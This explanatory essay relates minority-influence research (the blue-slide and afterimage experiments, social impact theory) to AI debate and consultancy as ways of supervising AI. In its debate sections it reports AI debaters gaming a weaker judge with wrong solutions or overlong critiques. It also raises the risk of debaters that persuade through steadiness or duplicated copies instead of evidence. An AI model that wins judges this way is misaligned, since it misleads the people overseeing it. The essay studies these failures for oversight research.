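# How a persistently consistent AI dissenter shifts human judgment, and what that means for debate

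## Minority influence and AI debate: the terms and the question

Minority influence is a change in people's judgments that comes from a source whose view few others in the group share. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, and their best-known finding is that a dissenter who never wavers can sometimes change the minds of people in the majority. AI systems now argue with people too, and some proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on people judging such arguments. The question is whether an AI that dissents without wavering shifts human judgment in the same way, and whether it should.

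For example, a judge, the person who decides which answer is right, might be asked whether koalas are bears. She thinks they are. An AI answers that koalas are marsupials and that their closest living relatives are wombats. She doubts this because people call them koala bears, and the AI replies that European settlers chose the name by appearance. In the second round she brings up the claws, and the AI replies that unrelated climbing animals often have similar ones. In the third she wonders whether zoologists disagree, and the AI tells her they don't and describes the pouch. In the fourth she says only that she is still not convinced, and the AI repeats its answer. Her confidence in the AI's answer rises from 20% at the start to 70% at the end.

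The first three replies contained something she could check. The fourth added only that the AI still hadn't changed its position. That may have shifted her judgment anyway, but whether it should have is a separate question, because the AI could have held its position just as firmly for four rounds if it had been told to argue that koalas are bears.

### What the psychologists measured

Until the 1960s, most research on social influence dealt with majority influence, the pull toward the view most of a group holds. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) recounts that Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in Paris, instead asked how a person or school of thought with no authority and no credibility sometimes convinces everybody else. His answer was consistency, meaning that dissenters keep the same position over time and under challenge and, if there are several,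 agree with one another. In the founding experiment, in 1969, two people who always called blue slides green drew a few green answers from the rest of their group, while two who wavered drew hardly any.

Compliance is going along with others in public without changing one's private view. Conversion is a change in the private view, which may appear late or show up first on a related question. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Minority Influence and Conversion Behavior in a Perceptual Task*, add that a person can convert without being aware of it. They argue that majorities mostly produce compliance and minorities mostly produce conversion, because people test a persistent minority's claim against the facts while avoiding open agreement with it.

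To tell the two apart, researchers compare what people say in front of others with what they write down alone. They also separate direct influence, which is change on the disputed question, from indirect influence, which is change on related questions nobody argued about. For the koala judge, the direct measure is her verdict on koalas, and an indirect one might be whether she now doubts that red pandas are bears. Researchers can also repeat the questions a week later.

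Carried over to an AI dissenter, the theory gives four predictions:

1. A steady dissenter moves people more than a wavering one.
2. The change is larger in private than in public.
3. The change is larger on related questions than on the disputed one.
4. The change is larger some time later than right after the exchange.

Studies of human dissenters support these unevenly. Wood (1994), in *Minority Influence*, pooled 97 experiments and found that minorities whom people saw as especially consistent were especially influential, which is good support for steadiness. Minorities had the strongest effect on measures that were both private and indirect. Their effect on the disputed question itself was weaker, even when people answered in private, so privacy alone does not seem to be enough. The evidence on delay is thinner. Butera and colleagues describe a study of beliefs about drugs in which a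 minority's indirect effect was still present after ten days, but this does not show that the effect grew.

Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence*, adds two qualifications that matter for machines. Groups that must reach a joint decision often do change openly and directly toward the minority, unlike people who read a message alone. And dissenters who stand firm must show some openness to other positions, or they come across as rigid. Repeating a sentence word for word is therefore a poor imitation of what Moscovici had in mind.

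### Debate as a way to supervise AI

AI debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for questions too hard for a person to check directly. In that version, both systems see a question and each states an answer, though they may give the same one and neither has to lie. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains exactly what the other loses.

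"AI safety via debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side believes nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only a single line of argument, not every consideration, but two strong opponents have picked that line while looking for each other's weakest point.

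Honest argument is supposed to win because, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A false answer stands only if every supporting step survives attack, so the opponent needs to find just one that doesn't. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Let H be a judge who can do only fast (polynomial-time) computation on a question q. Alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If one adviser may offer an argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), "there is an argument that H accepts", which is the class NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), "there is an argument that H accepts whatever the reply". Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for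 all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This is a large gain for a weak judge, but it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who applies H exactly, which a person who gives credit for firmness itself does not do.

A player who changes answers during the debate should lose. If Alice had answered Bob's Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose, since Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. "AI Safety via Debate" concedes that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. In the paper's one experiment, holding the liar to one answer made the judge, a simple image classifier, more accurate. The classifier correctly named a handwritten digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest player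 and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to commit to one false digit beforehand, but only to 74.4% if any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar.

So commitment helped the truth by giving the honest player a fixed target, which has little to do with how Moscovici's dissenters influenced people. The classifier had no information about which player was being consistent, so consistency itself could not sway it. The dissenters in the 1969 study had an audience that could see their consistency, and they offered no arguments.

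The verdicts matter beyond the question at hand because they train the debaters. In the 2018 proposal, copies of a model debate each other, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the behavior that won more likely next time. Human time is scarce, so a second model learns to predict human verdicts and scores most of the debates. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

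In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. One model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. A weaker model judges each exchange eight times. Alice's reward is the fraction of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remainder. In the comparison runs Alice had no critic, and she soon learned to win the judge over with wrong solutions. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, which closes about 45% of the gap to a model trained on the true answers.

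In early trials, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length, so Kenton and colleagues also had to impose a word limit. Steadiness could cause a similar problem, which is the main reason to care whether it persuades on its own. If human judges reward it regardless of what the arguments are worth, training on their verdicts will probably produce debaters who never concede, whether they are right or wrong.

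### Consultancy, the comparison condition

Researchers can test what an opponent contributes to a debate by removing the opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) called this setup consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer unopposed. The judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. The consultant had the full text and could reveal short quotations from it. Each consultant also had an assigned position, an answer to defend whether or not they would have chosen it, and this answer was wrong half the time.

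The judge and consultant alternated, and after each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who continued three times and finished at 80% on the right answer scores about −0.32 − 0.15 = −0.47. The logarithm rewards judges for reporting their true probabilities, and the small penalty per round discourages long sessions. The probabilities also show how the judge's view changes from round to round, which is useful for studying persistence.

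Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies when human experts argued. When GPT-4 took the experts' place, accuracy did not differ between the two formats. The researchers think this may be because GPT-4 was poor at arguing and deceiving.

They designed consultancy as a worst case of the ordinary way to train chatbots, in which people rate a single model's answers and may reward whatever sounds true. It also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person deciding whether to accept a single deployed model's answer as being in a consultancy. The koala judge is in the same position, and a better consultant does not help her. *Confirmation bias* (2025), summarising earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues, reports that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

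The coin flip is open to criticism because it makes consultancy look bad by forcing the model to argue for falsehoods. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) therefore also tests open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extends this choice to both sides of a debate. A proposer offers a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees, but neither may switch position during a round.

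When an AI holds firm, whether its position was assigned or chosen matters a lot to the judge. A consultant that must defend an assigned answer will hold it whether it is right or wrong, so the judge can't use its firmness to tell which. If a model chose its answer and is free to drop it, its firmness could give the judge some information about whether the answer is right.

### Who is the minority?

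Research on minority influence fits AI debate only loosely. A debate judge gives an immediate verdict on the disputed question, which is the kind of judgment the theory expects a minority to affect least. The training signal would miss any delayed or indirect change, which would stay with the judge, perhaps into the next debate. *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) notes that definitions of opinion minorities often require that they have no special competence or standing, but many people consult an AI because they think it knows more than they do. A judge who works alone also has no group to feel embarrassed in front of when agreeing with a deviant. If that embarrassment is what discourages open agreement, the gap between public and private change could shrink or vanish.

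The most obvious problem with applying the term "minority influence" to AI debate is that a two-sided debate has one debater on each side, so neither is outnumbered. In the 1969 experiment, the dissenters contradicted what each participant saw, what the others in the room said, and what nearly anyone would say when shown the blue slides. An AI can dissent from any one of these without dissenting from the other two.

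An AI debater can dissent from the judge's view. Once the judge has an opinion, one debater shares it and the other is outnumbered two to one. Irving and colleagues already worried about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, designed their experiments around judges who already held beliefs. They recorded those beliefs before the debate, arranged for about half of the judges to start out wrong, and kept the beliefs from the debaters. Some judges then answered a question on a different part of the same topic, which comes close to measuring indirect influence. The same kind of dissent occurs in persuasion tests where a chatbot argues against a user's opinion, in tests of whether a model keeps its answer when a user objects, and in debates before an AI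 judge that already leans one way.

An AI can also dissent from other advisers. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, put 127 people in group chats with three AI agents. In one condition, a single agent opposed the participant through four cycles of messages while the other two took the participant's side. The dissenter here is outnumbered, but it also contradicts the participant, so the design cannot fully separate disagreement with the participant from disagreement with the other agents. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) mixes agents with people and finds that the agents' influence depends on how well they agree at the start and how stable their wording stays. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) adds AI-generated counterarguments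 to groups in which senior members outnumber a junior one. Experiments on devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against their own group, are also relevant to this kind of dissent.

The last possibility is dissent from public consensus, which doesn't require a group in the room. Moscovici and Personnaz seated one participant with one confederate who called every blue slide green. Depending on the condition, the participant read on a sheet of paper that either 18.2% or 81.8% of earlier viewers had seen green. The confederate gave the same answers in both conditions, so only this figure determined whether they represented a minority or a majority. An AI that defends an unpopular claim to a single user is in the same position as the minority confederate, provided the user knows that the claim is unpopular.

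## The blue-slide experiment: two people who never wavered

In their 1969 experiment, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux wanted to find out whether the way a minority behaves can influence people by itself. The dissenters had very little besides their steadiness to persuade anyone, because they gave an answer that anyone could see was wrong and offered no arguments for it.

The teaching summary *Moscovici et al. (1969) Influence of a Consistent Minority* describes the procedure. Each group had four real participants and two confederates, who were secretly working for the experimenters. The participants were women studying liberal arts, law or social science. Everyone first took a colour-vision test together, partly to screen out anyone with poor colour vision. The test also showed the participants that the confederates had normal vision, so nobody could later blame colour blindness for a strange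 answer.

The group then sat in a row facing a screen and judged six blue slides, three of them brighter than the rest. The experimenters showed the set six times in varying order, which made 36 trials of 15 seconds each. On every trial each person said which colour she saw and rated the brightness from 0 to 5. In 32 groups, both confederates called the slide green on all 36 trials. In another 11 groups, they said "green" 24 times and "blue" 12 times, in random order. The two confederates always agreed with each other in both sets of groups, so the sets differed only in how consistent the confederates were over time.

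Butera and colleagues report that 8.42% of participants' answers were "green" when the confederates were steady. When the confederates wavered, the figure was 1.25%. This was not reliably higher than the 0.25% in a control condition, where six participants answered privately without confederates.

Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* adds that 32% of participants said "green" at least once. If that figure refers to the 128 people who faced steady confederates, about 41 of them gave all of the roughly 390 green answers. They averaged nine or ten each out of 36, so even the people who yielded mostly said "blue". The green answers were also concentrated in certain groups, with four or more in 14 of the 32. Since everyone answered aloud, some of the influence may have come from the first participant in a group to say "green" rather than from the confederates.

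The wavering confederates lost more influence than their fewer "green" answers would explain. They said "green" two-thirds as often as the steady pair, so if influence were proportional to the number of green answers participants heard, about 5.6% of the participants' answers would have been green. A likely reason for the much lower figure is that each slide was shown six times. Confederates who mixed their answers at random would call the same slide green on one trial and blue on another, which would make their judgment of its colour seem unreliable. They also agreed with the participants on a third of the trials. Participants therefore had ordinary reasons to discount the wavering pair, and we can't tell from this experiment whether firmness itself also had an effect.

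The steady pair also gave a separate report each time a slide appeared, unlike the AI in the koala example, which just repeated an old claim in its last round.

In *Studies in social influence III*, Moscovici and Lage (1976) repeated the procedure and added groups in which four confederates faced two participants. The table gives the share of green answers in both experiments.

| Who the participants heard | 1969 | 1976 |
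| --- | --- | --- |
| Two confederates, always "green" | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Two confederates, wavering | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Four confederates, always "green" | – | 40.16% |
| Four confederates, wavering | – | 12.07% |
| No confederates | 0.25% | 1.22% |

The minority results held up well, which is reassuring because the 1969 figure for wavering confederates rests on only 44 participants. Consistency helped the majority too. But four people who wavered drew slightly more green answers than two who never wavered, so a larger group can make up for inconsistency, at least in public.

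### The colour-threshold test

After the slides, the 1969 experimenters told participants that another researcher wanted their help with an unrelated study of vision. Each participant sat behind a cardboard screen and wrote down the colour of 16 discs. Three discs were plainly blue, three were plainly green, and the ten in between could look like either colour. Each disc appeared ten times, in random order. The experimenters could then work out each person's threshold, the point between blue and green at which she began to write "green".

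Participants who had heard the steady confederates had a threshold closer to the blue end than the control group, but those who had heard the wavering ones did not. Moscovici and Personnaz report that participants who had never said "green" aloud were more likely to call the discs green than those who had, which is the pattern expected from conversion.

The original paper interpreted the shift as a change in perception, but Moscovici and Personnaz later admitted that the results were "not entirely convincing" on this point. Participants had heard the steady pair say "green" 72 times, and may have been readier to use the word for a disc that could be called blue or green. Their private answers did change, and they had little reason to please the confederates in what they thought was another researcher's study. But the disc test can't show whether they saw the colours differently or only named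 them differently. It also came straight after the slides, so it gives no evidence about delayed change.

### What people infer from steadiness

Moscovici explains the effect through conflict. A person who keeps giving the same odd answer shows that she has a clear view, is committed to it and won't compromise. The others then have to consider that she might be right, unless they can easily dismiss her by blaming bad eyesight or bad intentions. The colour-vision test had already ruled out bad eyesight. Questionnaires after the 1969 experiment suggest that participants did not feel drawn to the confederates, but probably became less sure of their own answers.

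People seem to take steadiness as a sign of conviction more readily than as a sign of competence. In Moscovici and Personnaz's experiment, participants rated a steady confederate as somewhat less competent but more convincing when she represented a minority than when she represented a majority, though both differences were marginal. *The social psychology of minority influence* (Mugny and Pérez, 1991) describes a similar mixture in attribution theory, the study of how people explain one another's behaviour. On this account, a steady minority seems distinctive and resistant to pressure but not very credible. People find it hard to reconcile the low credibility with the resistance, which may make them think harder about the claim.

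Inferring conviction from persistence is often reasonable, because disagreeing with a whole room is unpleasant and a person who keeps doing it probably believes what she is saying. But belief is only weak evidence of accuracy, and in 1969 the participants were wrong even about the belief. The confederates were following a script, so their firmness was no more informative than that of an AI with an assigned position. A judge who knows how a debate works can allow for this, but the participants did not know about the script.

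### Answers that vary for a reason

If steadiness persuades because of what people infer from it, a dissenter who varies her answers might still seem consistent, provided that others can see why they vary. Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki tested this in 1974 with bright and dim blue slides shown in random order. Participants could name more than one colour if they saw more than one. In one condition the confederates always said "green". In the other two, their answers depended on the brightness. They called the bright slides "green" and the dim ones "green-blue" in one condition, and did the reverse in the other.

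Butera and colleagues report that the patterned answers drew more green responses from participants than plain repetition did. Participants also thought the confederates who gave patterned answers were more confident and better at seeing colours than they themselves were. Simply Psychology puts the influence of patterned answers at around a fifth of trials and reports that answers with no obvious pattern had no influence.

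This helps explain why the wavering pair failed in 1969. Their answers also varied, but in a way unrelated to the slides. It also shows a weakness of plain repetition. When the slides visibly change in brightness and "green-blue" is an available answer, someone who says "green" every time may not seem to be looking. A human judge might react the same way to an AI that gives the same reply to two different objections, so the AI would probably do better to keep its conclusion but give different reasons in response to each objection.

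### Rigid and flexible dissenters

Steady dissent can also backfire. Experiments going back to 1951 found that groups often reject a member who keeps disagreeing. Wolf found in 1979 that steady dissenters had less influence in close-knit groups, especially when the group could easily expel them.

Gabriel Mugny, a social psychologist in Geneva, thought the trouble came from treating the majority as a single opponent. He separated the people in power, who set the rules, from the population that lives under them. A minority has to be uncompromising toward the people in power, or nobody will recognise it as an alternative, but it should be willing to negotiate with the population. For example, an environmental group might refuse every deal with a polluting company while accepting that local people still need to drive to work.

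Mugny tested this with written texts from ecologist, antimilitarist and xenophobic groups. He kept the position the same and changed the slogans. In the rigid version, the group was "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, while in the flexible version it was only "rather" in favour on some of them. Readers thought both versions equally consistent but noticed the difference in rigidity. The flexible texts generally had more direct influence, while indirect influence was usually about the same. In some studies the rigid minority did worse, particularly when readers could blame its stance on its members' personalities.

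So people can tell consistency from rigidity. If the finding carries over to AI, a judge who has just read a debate should respond better to a debater that keeps its answer but grants minor points than to a rigid one. The rigid debater would lose votes right away, even if any influence it had on related questions didn't suffer.

In a mock-jury experiment that Simply Psychology credits to Nemeth, three participants and one confederate had to agree on compensation for the victim of a ski-lift accident. The confederate began by arguing for a low sum. When the confederate refused to move, the group's decision did not change. When the confederate moved part of the way toward the others, they moved toward the confederate as well.

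The two tasks are very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the blue-slide experiment. Jurors can compromise on a sum of money. Suppose the three jurors favour $100,000 and the confederate opens at $20,000. If the confederate then offers $50,000, the jurors may come down to $80,000 just to reach an agreement, without changing their minds about what the victim deserves. The slide groups had no halfway point between "blue" and "green", and they didn't have to reach a joint decision as the jury did. The jury experiment is therefore good evidence that concessions help in bargaining, but much weaker evidence that they change beliefs. Most AI debates have just two possible answers, so a debater can make concessions about its arguments but not about its answer.

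### Social impact theory

Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, argued that minorities do not need a theory of their own. In their account, all social influence depends on three things:

impact = f(S × I × N)

S is the strength of the sources, which includes their status and ability. I is their immediacy, or how close they are to the person in space or time. N is how many of them there are. Because the three multiply, an increase in any one of them matters more when the others are large. Each extra source adds less than the one before, which gives a second formula:

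impact = sN^t, with t less than 1

Here s is the impact of a single source in that situation. As an illustration, take s = 10 and t = 0.5. One dissenter has an impact of 10 × 1^0.5 = 10. Three dissenters have an impact of 10 × 3^0.5 ≈ 17.3, so tripling the number of dissenters increases the impact by about 73%. If steadiness doubled s, one steady dissenter would have an impact of 20, more than three who wavered.

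Latane and Wolf fitted the exponent to several sets of data. In one field experiment, researchers asked 1,008 people on a university campus to sign "yes" or "no" to questions about local newspapers. Some sheets already had between 1 and 12 signatures in one column and none in the other. A single signature won over 20% of the people who would otherwise have signed on the opposite side. Influence grew roughly as 24N^0.38, where N is the number of signatures. In another experiment, people formed impressions of a stranger from one-word descriptions by up to 24 acquaintances, and the exponent was 0.49. Signatures on a page don't show whether anyone held firm under pressure, so influence doesn't require a display of steadiness.

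When a group is divided, the theory allows two calculations. Someone who has not taken a side feels the majority's impact minus the minority's. Someone who belongs to the majority feels the minority's impact divided by that of her own side, because she shares the pressure with the others on it. In both cases, the theory predicts that an ordinary minority will mostly weaken conformity to the majority and rarely win people over.

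Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments from the 1950s fit this prediction. Confederates unanimously gave a wrong answer about the length of a line. Participants went along with them 33% of the time, but only 13% when one other person gave the right answer. Conformity also fell sharply when the lone dissenter's answer was even more wrong than the majority's. That dissenter can't have persuaded anyone that the extreme answer was correct, but still made it easier to disagree with the majority.

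### Results that separate the two accounts

The main 1969 result fits both Moscovici's account and social impact theory. Latane and Wolf count behavioural style as a form of strength, so both accounts predict that a steady minority will have more influence than a wavering one.

Moscovici and his colleague Faucheux held that a lone dissenter could be more influential than a small group, since one person finds it easier to stay consistent, whereas social impact theory predicts that more dissenters will have more influence. In 1977 Nemeth, Wachtler and Endicott put one, two, three or four confederates in groups with six participants and had them call blue slides "blue-green". Three confederates had more influence than one or two, which favours social impact theory, but the influence of four did not differ reliably from that of any other number. Latane and Wolf found that a curve with an exponent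 of 0.5 fitted these data slightly better than a straight line. They also noted that the experiment was flawed because participants answered aloud, so each one who gave in made the minority larger.

The number of dissenters matters for AI because anyone who can run one agent can easily run three copies of it. If people are swayed by how many dissenters there are, the copies will add influence without adding evidence.

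The 1976 experiment supports social impact theory on public answers, although the majority's advantage was larger than the theory predicts with the illustrative exponent of 0.5. Dividing one side's impact by the other's gives (2/4)^0.5 ≈ 0.71 for the steady minority and (4/2)^0.5 ≈ 1.41 for the steady majority, so the majority should have twice the effect. It drew four times as many green answers. The comparison is rough because the share of green answers need not rise in proportion to impact.

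The 1976 private test is much harder for social impact theory to explain. If influence were a single quantity, four steady confederates should have moved the colour threshold further than two. Butera and colleagues report that only the steady minority moved it. Latane and Wolf accept that their theory makes no separate predictions for public and private change. They also cite two experiments from 1980 that did not support Moscovici's claim that majorities produce public change and minorities produce private change.

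The patterned answers are also a problem for social impact theory. It can account for them by assuming that a sensible pattern increases a source's strength (S), but nothing in the theory predicted this. If it counts any successful style as strength after the fact, S explains very little. Moscovici's account explains the patterned answers better because it starts from what observers conclude about the dissenter, though it needed some revision to allow for rigidity.

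A more recent result doesn't fit neatly with either theory. In a 2018 study that Simply Psychology summarises, Centola and colleagues had online groups agree on a name for something, then introduced confederates who steadily promoted a different one. The groups kept the old name when confederates made up less than about 25% of members, and switched quickly above that share. Steadiness was therefore not enough below the threshold, and there was no sign that the first few dissenters counted most. But people in a coordination task have good reason to use whatever name the others use, so the study is better evidence about conventions than about beliefs.

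Latane and Wolf also think that a minority converts people only when its position is "inherently and demonstrably more correct". In their view, the members of a majority sometimes keep one another from noticing that the facts have changed, and a persistent dissenter makes them look again. That would be reassuring for AI debate, since steadiness would then mostly help the truth. The blue-slide experiment may contradict their claim, because the steady confederates were calling blue slides green. If they really changed how participants saw the discs, they converted people to a false answer, and the claim is wrong. If participants had only become readier to say "green", the claim survives. The disc test can't show which of the two happened.

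## The afterimage experiment and the search for delayed, private change

The disc test in the 1969 experiment left open whether the steady confederates had changed what people saw or only which word they used. The difference matters for conversion theory, which Moscovici had developed by 1980. It predicts that a persistent minority changes people's private judgment, while a majority mostly changes what they say in public.

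### Two ways to handle a disagreement

Suppose nearly everyone in a room calls a blue slide green. People expect a majority to be right, so someone who sees blue wonders why she doesn't see what the others see. She compares their answers with her own and pays little attention to the slide. Moscovici called this social comparison. She may say "green" to end the disagreement. But she never took a fresh look at the slide, so when she judges a similar one alone, she says "blue" as before.

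Now suppose that only one or two people call it green. She assumes they are wrong, and would forget about it if they said it only once. If they keep saying it, and she can't blame their eyesight or their motives, she starts to wonder whether they might be right and looks at the slide to check. Moscovici called this validation. She still avoids saying "green", which would make her a deviant as well. But she has spent time trying to see what they see, and this may change how she judges the slide once they have gone.

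All four predictions follow from this account. Steadiness matters because it prompts the checking. People are reluctant to join the deviants, so they hold back from agreeing openly, and the change should appear in private, on related questions, or after some time.

Butera and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which Personnaz and Guillon looked for the two processes directly. Either one participant who supported abortion debated three confederates who opposed it, or three such participants debated one confederate. Participants then listened to a recording of the discussion and reported what they had been thinking and feeling. Negative reactions increasingly concerned the content of the argument among participants who faced a minority, while among those who faced a majority they increasingly concerned the relationship with the others. This matches the theory's prediction, although participants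 were reconstructing their thoughts afterwards.

Validation also seems easy to prevent. In an experiment published by Mugny in 1984, people judged the lengths of lines, and a minority influenced them only on an indirect measure. When the experimenter first used a ruler to show that the task involved optical illusions, the minority had no influence of any kind. Participants could then attribute its odd answers to error, so they had no reason to check them. A judge who knows that language models make confident mistakes can explain an AI's disagreement in a similar way.

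### The afterimage as a private measure

People who stare at a coloured patch and then look at a white screen briefly see the complementary colour. A blue slide leaves a yellow-orange afterimage and a green slide leaves a red-purple one. Moscovici and Personnaz used this to test whether participants saw a blue slide differently or had only changed what they called it. A participant who had only picked up the word "green" should still report a yellow-orange afterimage, but if the slide looked greener to her, the afterimage should move toward red-purple. Participants didn't know how a colour relates to its afterimage and never heard the confederate describe one, so they could hardly have adjusted their answers to please anybody.

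The participants were 46 women at the University of Paris. Each sat in a dark room with one confederate. The slide appeared for ten seconds, followed by twenty seconds of white screen. Participants rated the afterimage on a nine-point scale that ran from yellow (1) through orange, red and pink to purple (9). The experiment had four phases:

1. For five trials, both women wrote down the colour of the slide and of the afterimage. The experimenter then handed out the invented figures that placed the confederate in a majority or a minority.
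2. For 15 trials, they named only the slide's colour, aloud. The confederate went first and always said "green".
3. For 15 trials, they again wrote down both colours in private.
4. The confederate left, saying she had an urgent appointment, and the participant did five more trials alone.

Each of these two conditions had 18 participants. Another ten formed a control group, who answered privately throughout and saw no figures. A second experiment repeated the majority and minority conditions with 14 participants each and five trials in every phase. The table gives the average afterimage scores, where higher numbers are closer to the complement of green.

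| Condition | Before influence | After, confederate present | After, confederate gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, minority | −0.20 | +0.27 | +0.34 |
| Experiment 1, majority | +0.20 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Experiment 1, control | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Experiment 2, minority | 5.10 | 6.35 | 6.59 |
| Experiment 2, majority | 5.06 | 4.85 | 4.71 |

The second experiment is easier to interpret because its two groups started almost level and its scores are on the original scale. The minority group moved about 1.5 points toward red-purple, while the majority group moved slightly the other way. In the first experiment, Moscovici and Personnaz standardised the scores within each phase, so the average across all participants is always about zero. A rise in one group must therefore be offset by a fall in at least one other, so the falls in the majority and control groups mean little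 by themselves. The minority group also started lowest, so some of its rise may have been a return to the average.

Only about five participants said "green" aloud in the first experiment. Their green answers made up roughly 5% of all answers and were no more common with a majority than with a minority. Under the theory, a majority should win more public agreement than that, though a single confederate may not exert enough pressure to test this. No participant admitted to being influenced.

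Moscovici and Personnaz called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established". But if it held up, it would be remarkable, because a stranger would have altered something close to sensation by repeating a wrong answer 15 times.

### The replications

The same journal issue carried two replications, which Butera and colleagues summarise. Doms and Van Avermaet found the shift with both a minority and a majority. Sorrentino, King and Leo tested only minority influence and found the shift only in participants who were suspicious about the experiment. Both results suggest that an odd answer from any source makes people look harder at the slide.

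Looking harder could produce the shift because the slide was not purely blue. It let through light from 430 to 540 nanometres, and the upper part of that range is green. In 1995 the psychologist Robin Martin tested this with a pure blue slide. The afterimages moved in the opposite direction, toward the complement of blue, again for both majority and minority sources. So participants may simply have been seeing each slide more accurately.

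Martin then ran five more experiments, reported in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* (1998), and found that afterimages drifted toward the complement of green from trial to trial within each phase. Drift can look like influence if the phases differ in length. Suppose ratings start every phase at 5.0 and rise by 0.1 per trial. A phase of five trials then averages 5.2 and a phase of 15 trials averages 5.7, a difference of half a point although nobody has influenced anyone. Martin found shifts only when there were more trials after the influence than before it, and they occurred with majorities as well as minorities. The shifts were stronger in suspicious participants.

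But drift doesn't explain the original results well. The largest shift in the first experiment came in the last phase, which had five trials, as the first phase did. The second experiment had five trials throughout and still produced a shift. Drift should also have affected the majority group as much as the minority group. With such small samples, the results could easily be due to chance, and suspicion may have differed between the groups, but neither explanation is certain. The evidence against the original finding is Martin's failure, in five attempts, to get a shift that depended on the source being a minority.

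In a note added before publication, Moscovici and Personnaz replied to Doms and Van Avermaet that the confederate's departure might have an effect of its own, whatever the source. They also wrote that "there are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality." This is a weak defence of a claim about afterimages that itself came from a laboratory.

The replications undermine the claim that a minority changes what people see. They also undermine the best evidence that minorities and majorities work through different processes, because any surprising answer seems to attract the extra attention that Moscovici expected only minorities to attract. They have much less bearing on opinions. Someone can think about nuclear power and change her mind without any change in her perception, and most research on minority influence concerns changes of opinion like this.

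### The review of 97 experiments

The 1994 review by Wood and colleagues pools 97 experiments, which makes it better evidence than any single one. It separated public measures of influence from private ones, and direct measures from indirect ones.

In a 1996 paper that summarises the review, Wood and colleagues describe the direct effects as small to moderate compared with people who received no message, whether people answered publicly or privately. Agreement was significantly greater on indirect private measures, where people were less aware that their answers were connected to the message. Majorities had more influence than minorities on the direct questions, both in public and in private, but about the same influence on the indirect private ones.

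These results support only part of conversion theory. Minorities do have more influence on related questions than on the disputed one. But majorities also change private views, which the theory says they mostly shouldn't. And minorities, who have less influence than majorities on direct measures, only match them on indirect ones.

*Attitude Change* (Wood, 2000) argues that people hold back from agreeing because of what agreement would imply about themselves. The similar results for public and private answers suggest that fear of embarrassment is not the main reason. A person who writes "I agree" on a sheet nobody else will see still knows that she has sided with a group she looks down on. Wood and colleagues found further support in an experiment where people who saw a minority group as negatively relevant to their own identity learned that the group shared their opinion, and then shifted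 their opinion away from the group's.

The pattern also depended on how researchers defined the minority. People agreed less on direct questions than on indirect ones when the source belonged to an unusual or stigmatised social group, but the two kinds of question gave similar results when the source was just a percentage, such as the 18% who hold some opinion. Whether an AI dissenter has mostly indirect influence may therefore depend on how people think agreeing with an AI reflects on them. Someone who would be ashamed to take a chatbot's side might also agree with it less on direct questions, while someone who uses one every day probably has no such reason to resist.

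The review linked influence to how consistent participants thought the minority was, which may differ from how consistently it behaved. People who have adopted a view may rate its advocate as more consistent because they now find the view sensible. The blue-slide experiments controlled what the confederates said, so they are better evidence that consistency causes influence. The review shows that the association extends well beyond the blue-slide task.

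### When majorities make people think

Later experiments gave further reasons to doubt that only minorities prompt careful thinking. In 1987 Diane Mackie had students listen to two confederates argue about American military policy, each giving four arguments. She then told the students which side most of their fellow students took. Students who disagreed with the majority moved toward it on both the issue and a related one, and the change was still there a week later. They had also thought more about the majority's arguments.

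In 2003, Martin and the social psychologist Miles Hewstone proposed that self-interest explains why some studies find that people think harder about a majority's message and others find that they think harder about a minority's. Participants thought harder about a majority's message when it argued for something they expected to hurt them, such as a single European currency. They thought harder about a minority's message when it argued for legalising voluntary euthanasia, which did not threaten their interests. A majority that wants something against people's interests is surprising and may be hard to ignore.

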